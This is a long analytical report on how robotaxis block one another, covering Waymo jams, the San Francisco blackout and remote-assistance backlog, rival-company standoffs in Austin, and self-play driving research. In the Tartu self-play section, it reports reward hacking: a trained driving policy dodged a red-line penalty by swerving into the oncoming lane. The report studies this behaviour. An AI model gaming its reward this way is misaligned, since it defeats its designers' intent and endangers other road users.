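In most of the larger jams, the cars all react to something in the same way. On April 16, 2024, six Waymos blocked the way to a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco, and Zhou reports that human drivers got out and moved traffic cones to get around them. In November 2026, Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, described 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street, also in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and Herger attributes the queue to the double solid line the cars would have had to cross to pass it.

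Human drivers would have handled that van in different ways. If each driver independently had an 80% chance of waiting behind it, the chance that 23 in a row all waited would be 0.8^23, or about 0.6%. Real drivers copy one another, so the true figure would be higher, but some would probably cross the line. If 23 cars run the same policy and get similar enough sensor readings, either all of them pass the van or all of them wait and block the street.

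The rule that produces the queue can be sensible. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), a Waymo executive pointed out that drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line but are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. The delay from waiting is small for one car, but a company that chooses the rule for thousands of cars also has to consider what happens when they all follow it in the same place. Waymo has been making its cars more assertive partly for that reason.

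Cars that react the same way can also end up meeting head-on. Zhou describes a video from November 15, 2024, in which two Waymos are stuck behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, has stopped partway through apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth is behind it. The van has narrowed the street, and the rear car in each line occupies the space the front car would need to back up, so any rule about who reverses would have to apply to the whole line.

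In Atlanta, the cars' routing brought them together. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) reports that residents of a northwest Atlanta neighborhood complained in May 2026 about empty Waymos circling their cul-de-sacs. One resident counted 50 cars between 6 and 7 one morning, according to The Washington Times (2026), which describes the circling as a holding pattern between rides. People then put signs in the street to keep the cars out, and a resident said that eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn around. Reports that the cars boxed one another in for about two hours are unconfirmed.

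Stimson (2026), in *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, also describes video of a backup on one of the streets. A single car could easily have turned around in a cul-de-sac, but eight cars routed to the same one, and facing the same sign, got in each other's way. Waymo told CBS News that it had "already addressed this routing behavior," according to a summary of BBC coverage, *Waymo autonomous vehicles stuck circling Atlanta cul-de-sac due to routing glitch*. That fits the view that the routing was at fault and that the trouble turning around was a consequence.

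### How remote assistance works

A Waymo can request remote assistance when it is unclear what to do. In remote assistance, staff at a distance answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path. Waymo's "fleet response" agents respond to questions from the driving software, according to what appears to be a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

A traffic light that has lost power shows how this works. In an answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service in the state, Waymo (2026) described roughly this sequence:

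1. The car detects a signal with no light showing. By default, it treats the intersection as a four-way stop.
2. In some cases, the software also sends a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed.
3. The car waits until an agent deals with the request, which usually happens promptly.
4. Once it has an answer, the car drives on under its own control.
5. If it still can't continue, someone has to go and retrieve it.

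Emergency crews have a separate procedure. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transportation, fire, police and emergency departments, explains that firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so a firefighter can drive it away. Dispatchers can also call a company hotline.

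The system depends on what happens in step 3. Bryant Walker Smith wrote earlier in 2025 that he did not know what a Waymo did while it waited for help, and he repeats this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He thinks a system is rightly classified as fully automated if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a "minimal risk condition," the engineering term for a stop in a reasonably safe state. He has pushed for a minimum standard for such stops for four years. Waymo confirmed in its answer to the regulator that some of its cars stood still at the intersection, which is harmless for ten seconds but seriously obstructs traffic if it lasts half an hour.

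Waymo told San Francisco officials at a March 2026 hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about one operator for every 43 cars. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details Waymo's representatives declined to disclose at that hearing.

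Such a ratio works as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars share 20 agents and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The agents can then handle 40 requests a minute. If each car requests help about once an hour, for unrelated reasons, about 13 requests arrive per minute, and chance variation will almost never bring that number near 40.

Now suppose a power cut makes each of 800 cars request help after every 10 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, about 80 requests would arrive each minute, twice what the agents can handle. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off. At 40 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 10, so about 400 cars are stationary at any moment. Doubling the number of agents or halving how often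 cars request help would remove most of the waiting.

### The December 20 power outage

Two weeks after the dead-end standoff, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped before entering an intersection and others partway across.

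Waymo gave its first full explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also produced "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion. Waymo said it had set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

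According to the later filing, signals began going dark around noon, and Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started bringing some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

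At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events," which the state commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. KQED and SFCTA both reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars, so some must have stopped more than once.

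The number of stops overstates the failures at dark signals, since Waymo includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It is also a poor measure of severity, because a three-minute stop counts the same as a fifty-minute one. SFCTA reports that Waymo would not disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate either, because some stops happened elsewhere and some cars crossed successfully after a long wait.

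Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city logged 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though SFMTA warns that the city's records are incomplete. The city recorded more than one vehicle in a quarter of them. In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo also stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

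The hotline for reporting stuck cars became overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA's account of the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars that had overloaded the service meant to keep them from getting stuck.

The failure began when many cars reacted to dark signals in the same way. They sent the same query to the staff they all relied on, so each car's wait depended on how many others had sent one before it. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not of the driving software. That is fair as far as the crossings go, but the software's designers had also decided that a car without an answer would stay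 where it was, which turned a staffing problem into blocked streets.

The overload explains only part of what went wrong that day. More than two and a half hours before requests surged, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units. The hotline had also had problems before. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, and the city says Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

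### Waymo's changes and the regulators

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, telling officials that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. The company also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave the supervisors no numbers.

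Marking the region addresses the right part of the problem because it reduces the number of questions instead of trying to answer them faster. But it works only if someone has foreseen the question. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several more stalled on flooded streets in November. An instruction about dark traffic lights would not have helped with a crowd or a flood. A more general remedy would be for a car to pull out of the traffic lane whenever an answer takes too long, although in a jam it may have nowhere to go.

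State regulators asked questions but do not appear to have published findings about the cause. Shortly after the outage, the Public Utilities Commission told Reuters that it was "looking into specifics," according to a report carried by Republic World (2025). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo kept its stall figures confidential at a conference in January. Waymo released them voluntarily three weeks later. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address.

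San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and to have companies test those plans with local agencies. Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and bring down phone networks at once, so the cars might need remote guidance more often but be unable to request it.

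A 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave operators until July 1, 2026, to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The line should help with cars that are already stuck, if the person who answers can move them.

### How often Waymos block one another

Neither Waymo nor its regulators publish a rate, per mile or per trip, for Waymos obstructing other Waymos. The main federal data set covers crashes, so it omits standoffs without contact. Minor crashes can now go unreported too. Waymo (2025) writes in its safety data release notes that since June 2025 a collision without injuries generally has to involve more than $1,000 in damage, a single vehicle, or the company's car striking something to be reportable. Waymo also mentions an earlier report involving two of its cars, one of them parked. Zhou found more than 1,400 Waymo crash reports up to November 2025,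 but the data don't distinguish crashes with human drivers from crashes with other autonomous vehicles.

The state's stoppage reports would be more useful, since they cover cars that stop without hitting anything. But Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures, and San Francisco says it has no access to the detailed reports. Anyone who obtained the detailed reports would still have to sort them by cause, because a car stuck behind a delivery van and a car stuck facing another Waymo both count as stoppages.

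Videos don't show how often robotaxis block one another, because people film the jams and not the thousands of meetings that go smoothly. A clip often doesn't show the cause either. Motor1 (2026) describes two Waymos that stood at a traffic light through ten green cycles. The cause could have been a shared reaction, a wait for remote assistance or a fault in the front car alone.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 82.4 million of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. The known incidents are very few for that distance, but a rate per mile would understate how often jams occur when two Waymos need the same space, because most of those miles involved no such conflict. A better measure would be the number of jams per meeting between two Waymos that needed the same space.

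Meetings between one company's robotaxis increase faster than its fleet. If a company doubles the number of cars on the same streets, twice as many cars each meet about twice as many others from the fleet, so the total number of meetings roughly quadruples. According to Zhou, Waymo's paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 450,000 in December. Some of that growth came from new areas, but wherever the number of cars on the same streets grew as fast as total rides, meetings between Waymos would have more than tripled in those eight months.

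## Robotaxis of rival companies meeting in Austin

In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars also meet robotaxis from Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Each company develops its own driving software, so no company can set a yielding rule for all the cars. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes Austin as the only city in the world where all three services operate.

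### Three services in one city

Waymo began limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It started paid service in March 2025, and 凤凰网 puts the fleet at about 250 cars in a 140-square-mile area. Tesla followed in June 2025. In early 2026 it had fewer than 40 cars in service, many still carrying human safety monitors, according to Government Technology's *Tesla, Waymo Report New Crashes as Robotaxis Face Scrutiny*.

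Zoox began putting its vehicles, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on downtown streets in March 2026. It had riders by July, when a car rear-ended an occupied Zoox that had stopped for a pedestrian and a dog, according to a federal crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. Tesla opened rides in the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, to the public on September 4, 2026.

These dates and fleet sizes come mostly from press reports, not from the companies. Tesla's current fleet size in Austin is especially uncertain. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that registrations for Tesla's robotaxi service passed 1,000 in late October, but that figure covers all of Texas.

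Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, and new state rules were not due until May 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Austin therefore probably can't require the companies to report standoffs. The incidents local officials have described mostly concern emergencies and school buses. Two examples each involved only one robotaxi. The Austin Chronicle reports that a Waymo backed over a fire hose in October 2025 and got stuck when the hose filled with water. In March 2026, a Waymo on its way to a rider blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, which the company confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

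### The October standoff

*First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), posted on October 26, 2026, includes a video of a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab facing off while pedestrians watched. Herger doesn't name the city, but 凤凰网 places the scene in Austin, on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. It reports that the Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on and the Cybercab had become caught up with them.

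According to the person filming, the Waymo then kept edging forward and did not give way, while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room and came forward again without clearing the street. Neither report gives the length of the standoff, describes how it ended, or includes a statement from any of the companies.

凤凰网 attributes the jam to algorithms that cannot negotiate priority across companies, but the reported movements don't look like a simple clash of yielding rules. When one car pushes forward and another backs up, a game of chicken should end, so something else must have kept the street blocked.

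A third car may explain it. If the Waymo and the Zoox were nose to nose in a single lane, the Cybercab was presumably behind one of them. If it was behind the Zoox, backing up gave the Zoox room to reverse, but the street stayed blocked until the Zoox did so. If it was behind the Waymo, backing up helped only if the Waymo reversed too, and the Waymo was edging forward. As in the 2024 jam around the Amazon van, the side with two cars could yield only if both backed up, but here those cars came from different companies.

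Two cars that agree on who should go could still get stuck because of poor timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one car backs up, waits five seconds and tries again. The other creeps forward at half a meter per second because a vehicle is maneuvering in front of it. It covers 2.5 meters before the first car returns, and if it needs 10 meters to reach a gap where it can pull in, it never gets there. Both policies are reasonable. A company that wrote both could make the wait long enough for the creeping car, but a company that wrote only one would first have to learn how the other company's cars behave.

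The October standoff is the best publicly known candidate for a standoff caused by rival companies' vehicles yielding in incompatible ways. But as with the "Waymo Chicken" clip, the narrow gap or a wait for remote assistance could also explain it. The logs from all three vehicles would probably be enough to determine the cause.

### A wrong-lane turn and a near miss

The cause is clearer in an incident that Chase Dowling, a Cybercab passenger, posted about on November 3. According to Alvarez, Dowling wrote that a Waymo "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane" while another Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. Photographs show the first Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab and the second close behind it. Again, there is no company statement and no account of how the cars got free.

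If Dowling's account is right, one car's clear error caused this standoff and a blocked exit prolonged it. The Cybercab had the right of way, because the Waymo in front was in its lane. The Cybercab could not back up, even if its policy was to yield. The Waymo in front could have reversed, but it had just turned at a traffic light, so it might have had to back into the intersection, which a cautious policy may not allow.

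The mix of companies probably mattered little here. A human driver in the Cybercab's place would have been between the same two cars, but might have squeezed around the first Waymo or waved at the drivers behind to make room.

*Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a near miss in February, rather than a standoff, shown in a video that an influencer posted from inside a driverless Tesla. A Waymo turned onto the road toward the Tesla and appeared to cross the yellow lines, and the Tesla swerved. The influencer wrote that the Waymo had come in at "a steeper angle than expected." Waymo had not replied to a request for comment when the article appeared.

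This again looks like an error by one car that the other recovered from. If anything, it is a mildly encouraging sign for rival policies sharing a road, since the Tesla handled an unexpected move. The video can't show whether the cars would have touched if the Tesla had held its course.

Whether an encounter is called a near miss also depends on who describes it. In June 2015, Fortune (2015) relayed a Reuters report that a self-driving Google car had cut off one from Delphi, a parts supplier, and forced it to abandon a lane change. The source was a Delphi executive who had been riding in the company's car. Delphi then disputed the report and said it had not been a near miss. Both Austin accounts of a Waymo turning badly come from people riding in Teslas, so they are weak evidence of which company's cars make more mistakes.

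### Crashes between automated vehicles

The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report "certain crashes" involving automated vehicles. None of the three Austin incidents would appear in this data unless vehicles touched.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviews the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Without duplicates, there were 977 incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation in control. The paper mentions two minor sideswipes between vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, in April and May 2023, but as examples, not a total. Those two and the known contacts between Waymos amount to a handful of crashes between automated vehicles, each between vehicles from the same company.

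The data could still include a crash between rivals, because the reports make such a crash hard to find. The Phoenix airport report, as copied by Platform Aeronaut, lists the other vehicle as an "SUV," even though it was another Waymo. Only the written description shows that both cars were driving themselves. Companies redact parts of nearly all these descriptions and sometimes black out the whole text, according to Teoh and colleagues.

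If a Waymo hit a Zoox, each company would file its own report with its own vehicle as the subject. The reports carry an incident number meant to link accounts of the same crash. Teoh and colleagues write that the number works at the level of the reporting company, so it can fail to do this. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) disagrees, having found that the number linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers. But the companies in each pair were reporting on the same car, so these links don't show that the number would connect reports from two competitors.

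Jang also merged five pairs of reports by hand because their descriptions cited each other's report numbers. Those pairs would be a good place to start looking for crashes between automated vehicles.

The published analyses were designed to answer other questions. Wiacek (2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes for the regulator in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Jang covers 2,450 incidents through August 2026, using a language model to sort the descriptions by crash type, vehicle movement and other details. The form the model fills in has no entry for whether the other vehicle was automated, but adding one would be easy.

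Such a search should also include parking lots. Teoh and colleagues excluded 88 incidents that were not on public roads, and Jang removed 222 parking-lot filings. This was reasonable because they were comparing automated vehicles with police data on human drivers, which usually omit private property. But these rules would have excluded the best-documented collision between two Waymos, which happened in a parking lot.

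Even a complete list of crashes might miss most failures to coordinate. The automated vehicle had already stopped in 429 (58%) of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, driverless cars were stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Rival robotaxis that tend to stop when something goes wrong should rarely hit one another, but they may often block one another.

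Raw crash totals are no better for comparing the companies, because they don't account for miles driven. Tesla had reported 15 crashes in Austin by early 2026, according to Government Technology, but Waymo is the only one of these companies that publishes its driverless mileage. For Austin in 2024, Teoh and colleagues calculated 3.6 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's figure is based on only two crashes, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The figure also covers a period before Waymo's paid service and Tesla's robotaxis arrived in Austin.

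### Comparing same-company and mixed-company meetings

Researchers would again need a rate per contested meeting, rather than per mile, to show whether rivals coordinate worse than copies do, and they would need a separate rate for each pairing of companies. Neither the federal data nor any of the studies of it includes such a count.

Some pairings can meet far more often than others. Suppose Austin had 250 Waymos and, to use invented numbers, 100 Teslas and 50 Zooxes, with all cars equally likely to meet. Those cars would form 37,300 possible pairs from the same company and 42,500 from different companies. Rivals would then account for 53% of standoffs even if every pairing were equally risky. Their share of videos would probably be higher still, because a standoff between three brands makes a better clip.

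A fair comparison would also match the meetings by street width, parked cars, time of day and the number of vehicles behind each car. Zoox's cars mostly serve the city center, so meetings between a Waymo and a Zoox are more likely to happen on crowded downtown streets than meetings between two Waymos. The comparison would also need meetings between robotaxis and human drivers in the same places, to show how much of the trouble comes from the street.

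If failures are rare, the samples must be large. Suppose a jam results from one in 10,000 contested meetings between cars from the same company, and from two in 10,000 between cars from rival companies. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 235,000 meetings of each kind, which would produce about 24 jams between cars from the same company and 47 between rivals.

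The companies could probably gather most of this from recordings they already make. A Waymo's cameras should be able to tell a Zoox from an ordinary car, so Waymo could count its meetings with Zooxes and measure how long each took to clear. To explain a failure, though, it would also need to know what the other car's software detected and planned. MIT and Cornell were able to reconstruct their 2007 collision because they pooled their logs, but no rule appears to require robotaxi companies to do the same after a standoff.

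## Policies trained against copies of themselves

Robotaxi companies keep their logs private, but researchers can simulate the same encounter between two cars as often as they like and record what both do. Many of these researchers now train driving policies by self-play, in which a policy learns from the experience of all its copies at once. The software usually has no rule for which car should yield, and the habits the copies learn may not match the rules of the road.

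### How self-play training works

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe a fairly small system at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The team eventually wants to drive a real car in Tartu, so its simulator uses a detailed map of the city. The simulator represents vehicles and lanes as simple shapes instead of camera images, which makes it fast enough to run thousands of scenes at once. Training goes roughly like this:

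1. The simulator picks a patch of the city 200 meters across and places 32 vehicles in it, from bicycles to buses. Each gets a route of up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart. The simulator also adds parked vehicles and pedestrians who walk along fixed paths.
2. Ten times a second, each vehicle receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the layout of the road, and its own next two waypoints. It does not receive the other vehicles' destinations.
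3. The policy, a neural network, turns this into a probability for each of seven accelerations and 13 steering angles. The simulator draws one of each and moves the vehicle.
4. The vehicle earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and a little for moving along its lane. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light and harsh acceleration.
5. After a batch of driving, the training program compares how each action turned out with how well the network had predicted the vehicle would do. Actions that beat the prediction become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The program limits the size of each change so that one lucky batch cannot undo earlier learning.
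6. All the vehicles switch to the updated policy, and the cycle repeats for eight to ten days.

*TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy does.

The random draw in step 3 provides the symmetry breaking that identical cars need, and training can then turn a chance difference into a convention. Suppose cars approaching a crossing from the left happen to hesitate slightly more than cars from the right. Cars from the right then do better by going, so the next update makes them more likely to go, which makes yielding the better choice for cars from the left. After enough updates, cars from the left always yield. If cars from the right had hesitated more at first, the convention would be the reverse.

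A simulation full of identical drivers would prepare the policy for only one kind of driver. The Tartu team therefore draws most of the reward weights at random for each vehicle and gives the vehicle's own weights to the network as an extra input. This is reward conditioning, and it lets one network drive in many styles. The penalty for hitting another vehicle, for example, is

w(1 + 0.1v),

where v is the vehicle's speed in meters per second and w is its collision weight, drawn from between 0 and 1. At 10 meters per second, a vehicle with a weight of 1 loses 2 points in a crash, as much as it could earn from all eight waypoints. A vehicle with a weight of 0.05 loses only 0.1 points, less than half the value of one waypoint, so it can come out ahead by hitting something on the way. After training, researchers can choose the weights themselves and get a cautious or a reckless driver from the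 same network.

### Gigaflow

The Tartu system follows the design of Gigaflow, a much larger system from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles in each. The vehicles covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team used no recordings of human drivers.

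The policy took billions of training steps to learn to merge, counting each move by each car as a step. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one, and a copy of the policy controls each car. After 1 billion steps, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 5 billion, they had begun to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably.

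The finished policy beat the best earlier policies on three standard benchmarks, where the other cars follow hand-written rules. This is good evidence that self-play can produce a competent driver, but it may not show much about contested maneuvers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a competitive score on one of the three benchmarks. Self-play also may not be essential for good scores. *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over training one car at a time, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

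In a simulated city, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents, meaning collisions or cars leaving the road. All the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy, set to drive cautiously, so the figure does not apply to traffic that includes human drivers or other policies.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried to make the policy drive defensively, so that it would stay safe without other cars' cooperation. During training, up to 5% of the cars occasionally could not detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The remaining cars could not tell which ones these were.

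None of this work involved a real car. *Pictura* (2026) points out that cars trained at this scale act on data taken directly from the simulator, and that on-board sensors can rarely supply such data.

### Road rules that nobody programmed

Five years before Gigaflow, *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) showed that simulated cars can learn road rules without being rewarded for obeying them. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with small penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, which the team could make less reliable by blanking out some of its beams.

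The cars learned to stop at traffic lights, keep to lanes and leave a safe distance. They obeyed the lights more often when traffic was heavier or their scanners were less reliable. A car has little use for a traffic light when it can see that the crossing is clear, but when it can't see well, it benefits from a signal that the other drivers are also following.

The meaning of the signals was arbitrary. The cars received each light's state as a number, and Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy to learn which number it treated as green. On a simulated highway, the faster cars ended up on the right-hand side, the reverse of the usual custom in countries that drive on the right. Two training runs could therefore produce equally orderly traffic with incompatible rules.

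In a simulation of a real intersection, the cars followed first-come, first-served priority about 85% of the time. That figure probably overstates how well they had learned the rule, since a car that arrives well before another usually leaves first anyway.

Each car's reward depended mostly on its own trip, but all the cars shared one policy trained to maximize the sum of their rewards, so the experiment was also not a pure test of self-interest. A habit that delayed one car by one second and saved another three seconds would count as an improvement, whereas a company that trains its policy only for its own passengers might see it as a loss.

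### Who yields in the Tartu tests

Sisask and colleagues tested more directly whether cars trained by self-play cross in the order the law requires. They staged 63 conflicts at intersections and roundabouts on the Tartu map, each between a car on a main road and a car facing a stop line on a side road. They placed the cars so that they would collide if both kept a constant speed. Both cars ran the same trained policy, with the collision weight at its maximum.

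There were no collisions. The side-road car should have given way, but it did so in only 41% of the conflicts. The car on the main road yielded in the other 59%. The team then hid the stop lines from the cars and repeated all 63 conflicts. The outcome changed in one, where the side-road car had gone first and now yielded, as the law requires.

The policy had therefore settled who goes first without using the legal rule. The same car yielded in 62 of the 63 repeats, so something else in the scene must have decided the order, perhaps the cars' speeds and distances or the angle between the roads, but Sisask and colleagues do not identify it. The split between following and reversing legal priority isn't good evidence that the policy favoured reversing it, because 63 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly about one time in five.

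The team never penalized cars for crossing a stop line, because its map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so a penalty would have taught the cars to stop where they had no need to. Without it, the policy had no direct incentive to use the lines. The cars that Pal and colleagues trained had no direct incentive to obey traffic lights either, but they did so anyway. A plausible reason for the difference is that the Tartu cars had perfect information about the vehicles around them. Like the 2020 cars with reliable scanners, they could coordinate by watching each other and had little use for the stop lines.

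No collisions occurred in the 63 trials, which is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be almost 5%. The result also depends on both cars sharing the same unwritten convention. A driver on the main road who expects the side-road car to stop, as the law requires, could be unprepared if it doesn't.

Some of the policy's other behavior did match the law. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning. Following that rule benefits the car itself, since turning across another lane is dangerous. But at a crossing, either order works as long as both cars follow the same one, so self-play doesn't particularly favor the legal order.

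### When the other car is not a copy

The Tartu team also tested its policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator whose own cars follow hand-written rules. The policy sometimes ended up in a deadlock after pulling out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither moved to clear the road. This resembles the standoff on the narrow street, except that the oncoming car was one of CARLA's own and not a copy of the policy.

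Cars got stuck in 17% of the scenarios, including cases where a car stopped halfway through a tight turn. The rate of such blockages had been zero for Gigaflow's policy on the same benchmarks.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks. The one they examined most closely was in 15 collisions with other vehicles, two of them because it did not yield at a four-way stop. They also watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, it stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

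At traffic lights, the simulator did penalize a car for crossing the red line at the end of its own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed, the car avoided the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, collecting the reward without doing what the designer intended. It suggests that adding a penalty at stop lines might not be enough to produce proper yielding.

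Sisask and colleagues list "relying too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles" among the reasons their policies fell short of Gigaflow's. They don't elaborate, but the training setup suggests an explanation. When a car pulled out a little too early in training, it usually met a copy that braked or made room, so pulling out early worked, but it fails when the other driver doesn't adjust. On Waymax, a benchmark based on recorded street scenes, 11% of the failures the team reviewed happened when the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

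By comparison, the pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never made room for anyone. When a pedestrian was walking across a crosswalk, the policy let them go first in 85% of 64 tests, mostly by driving past behind them. When the pedestrian was waiting at the roadside, the policy stopped in only 39% of tests. This is consistent with the policy having learned to yield mainly to road users who won't make room for it.

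In the training records, avoiding a collision also seems to have depended on both drivers. Sisask and colleagues found that 49% of collisions late in training involved a vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1. Pairs in which both vehicles were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Because the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, exactly one vehicle was below 0.1 in 18% of pairs, and neither was in 81%. If the 49% includes the pairs in which both were below 0.1, these two groups accounted for 41% and 51% of collisions.

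| Vehicles in the pair with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate compared with the average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 times |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 times |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 times |

On these figures, replacing one of two careful drivers with a careless one makes a collision three to four times as likely, and replacing both makes it about 13 times as likely. The careful driver can compensate for only some of the other's carelessness. Part of the difference may come from how the simulator counts collisions, because it ends a vehicle's run after a collision if the weight is 0.5 or more, while careless vehicles drive on and can crash again.

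It is hard to tell how many of these problems a larger system would solve. The Tartu networks have about 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with Gigaflow's 6 million. The network in these tests trained on 57 years of driving, and Gigaflow's on 9,500. Larger networks did little better in the Tartu team's early trials, so network size may matter less than it seems. Gigaflow's training also included drivers who were inattentive or braked suddenly, which may have made a difference. Sisask and colleagues describe no such drivers in their training, although cars with a low collision weight drove recklessly.

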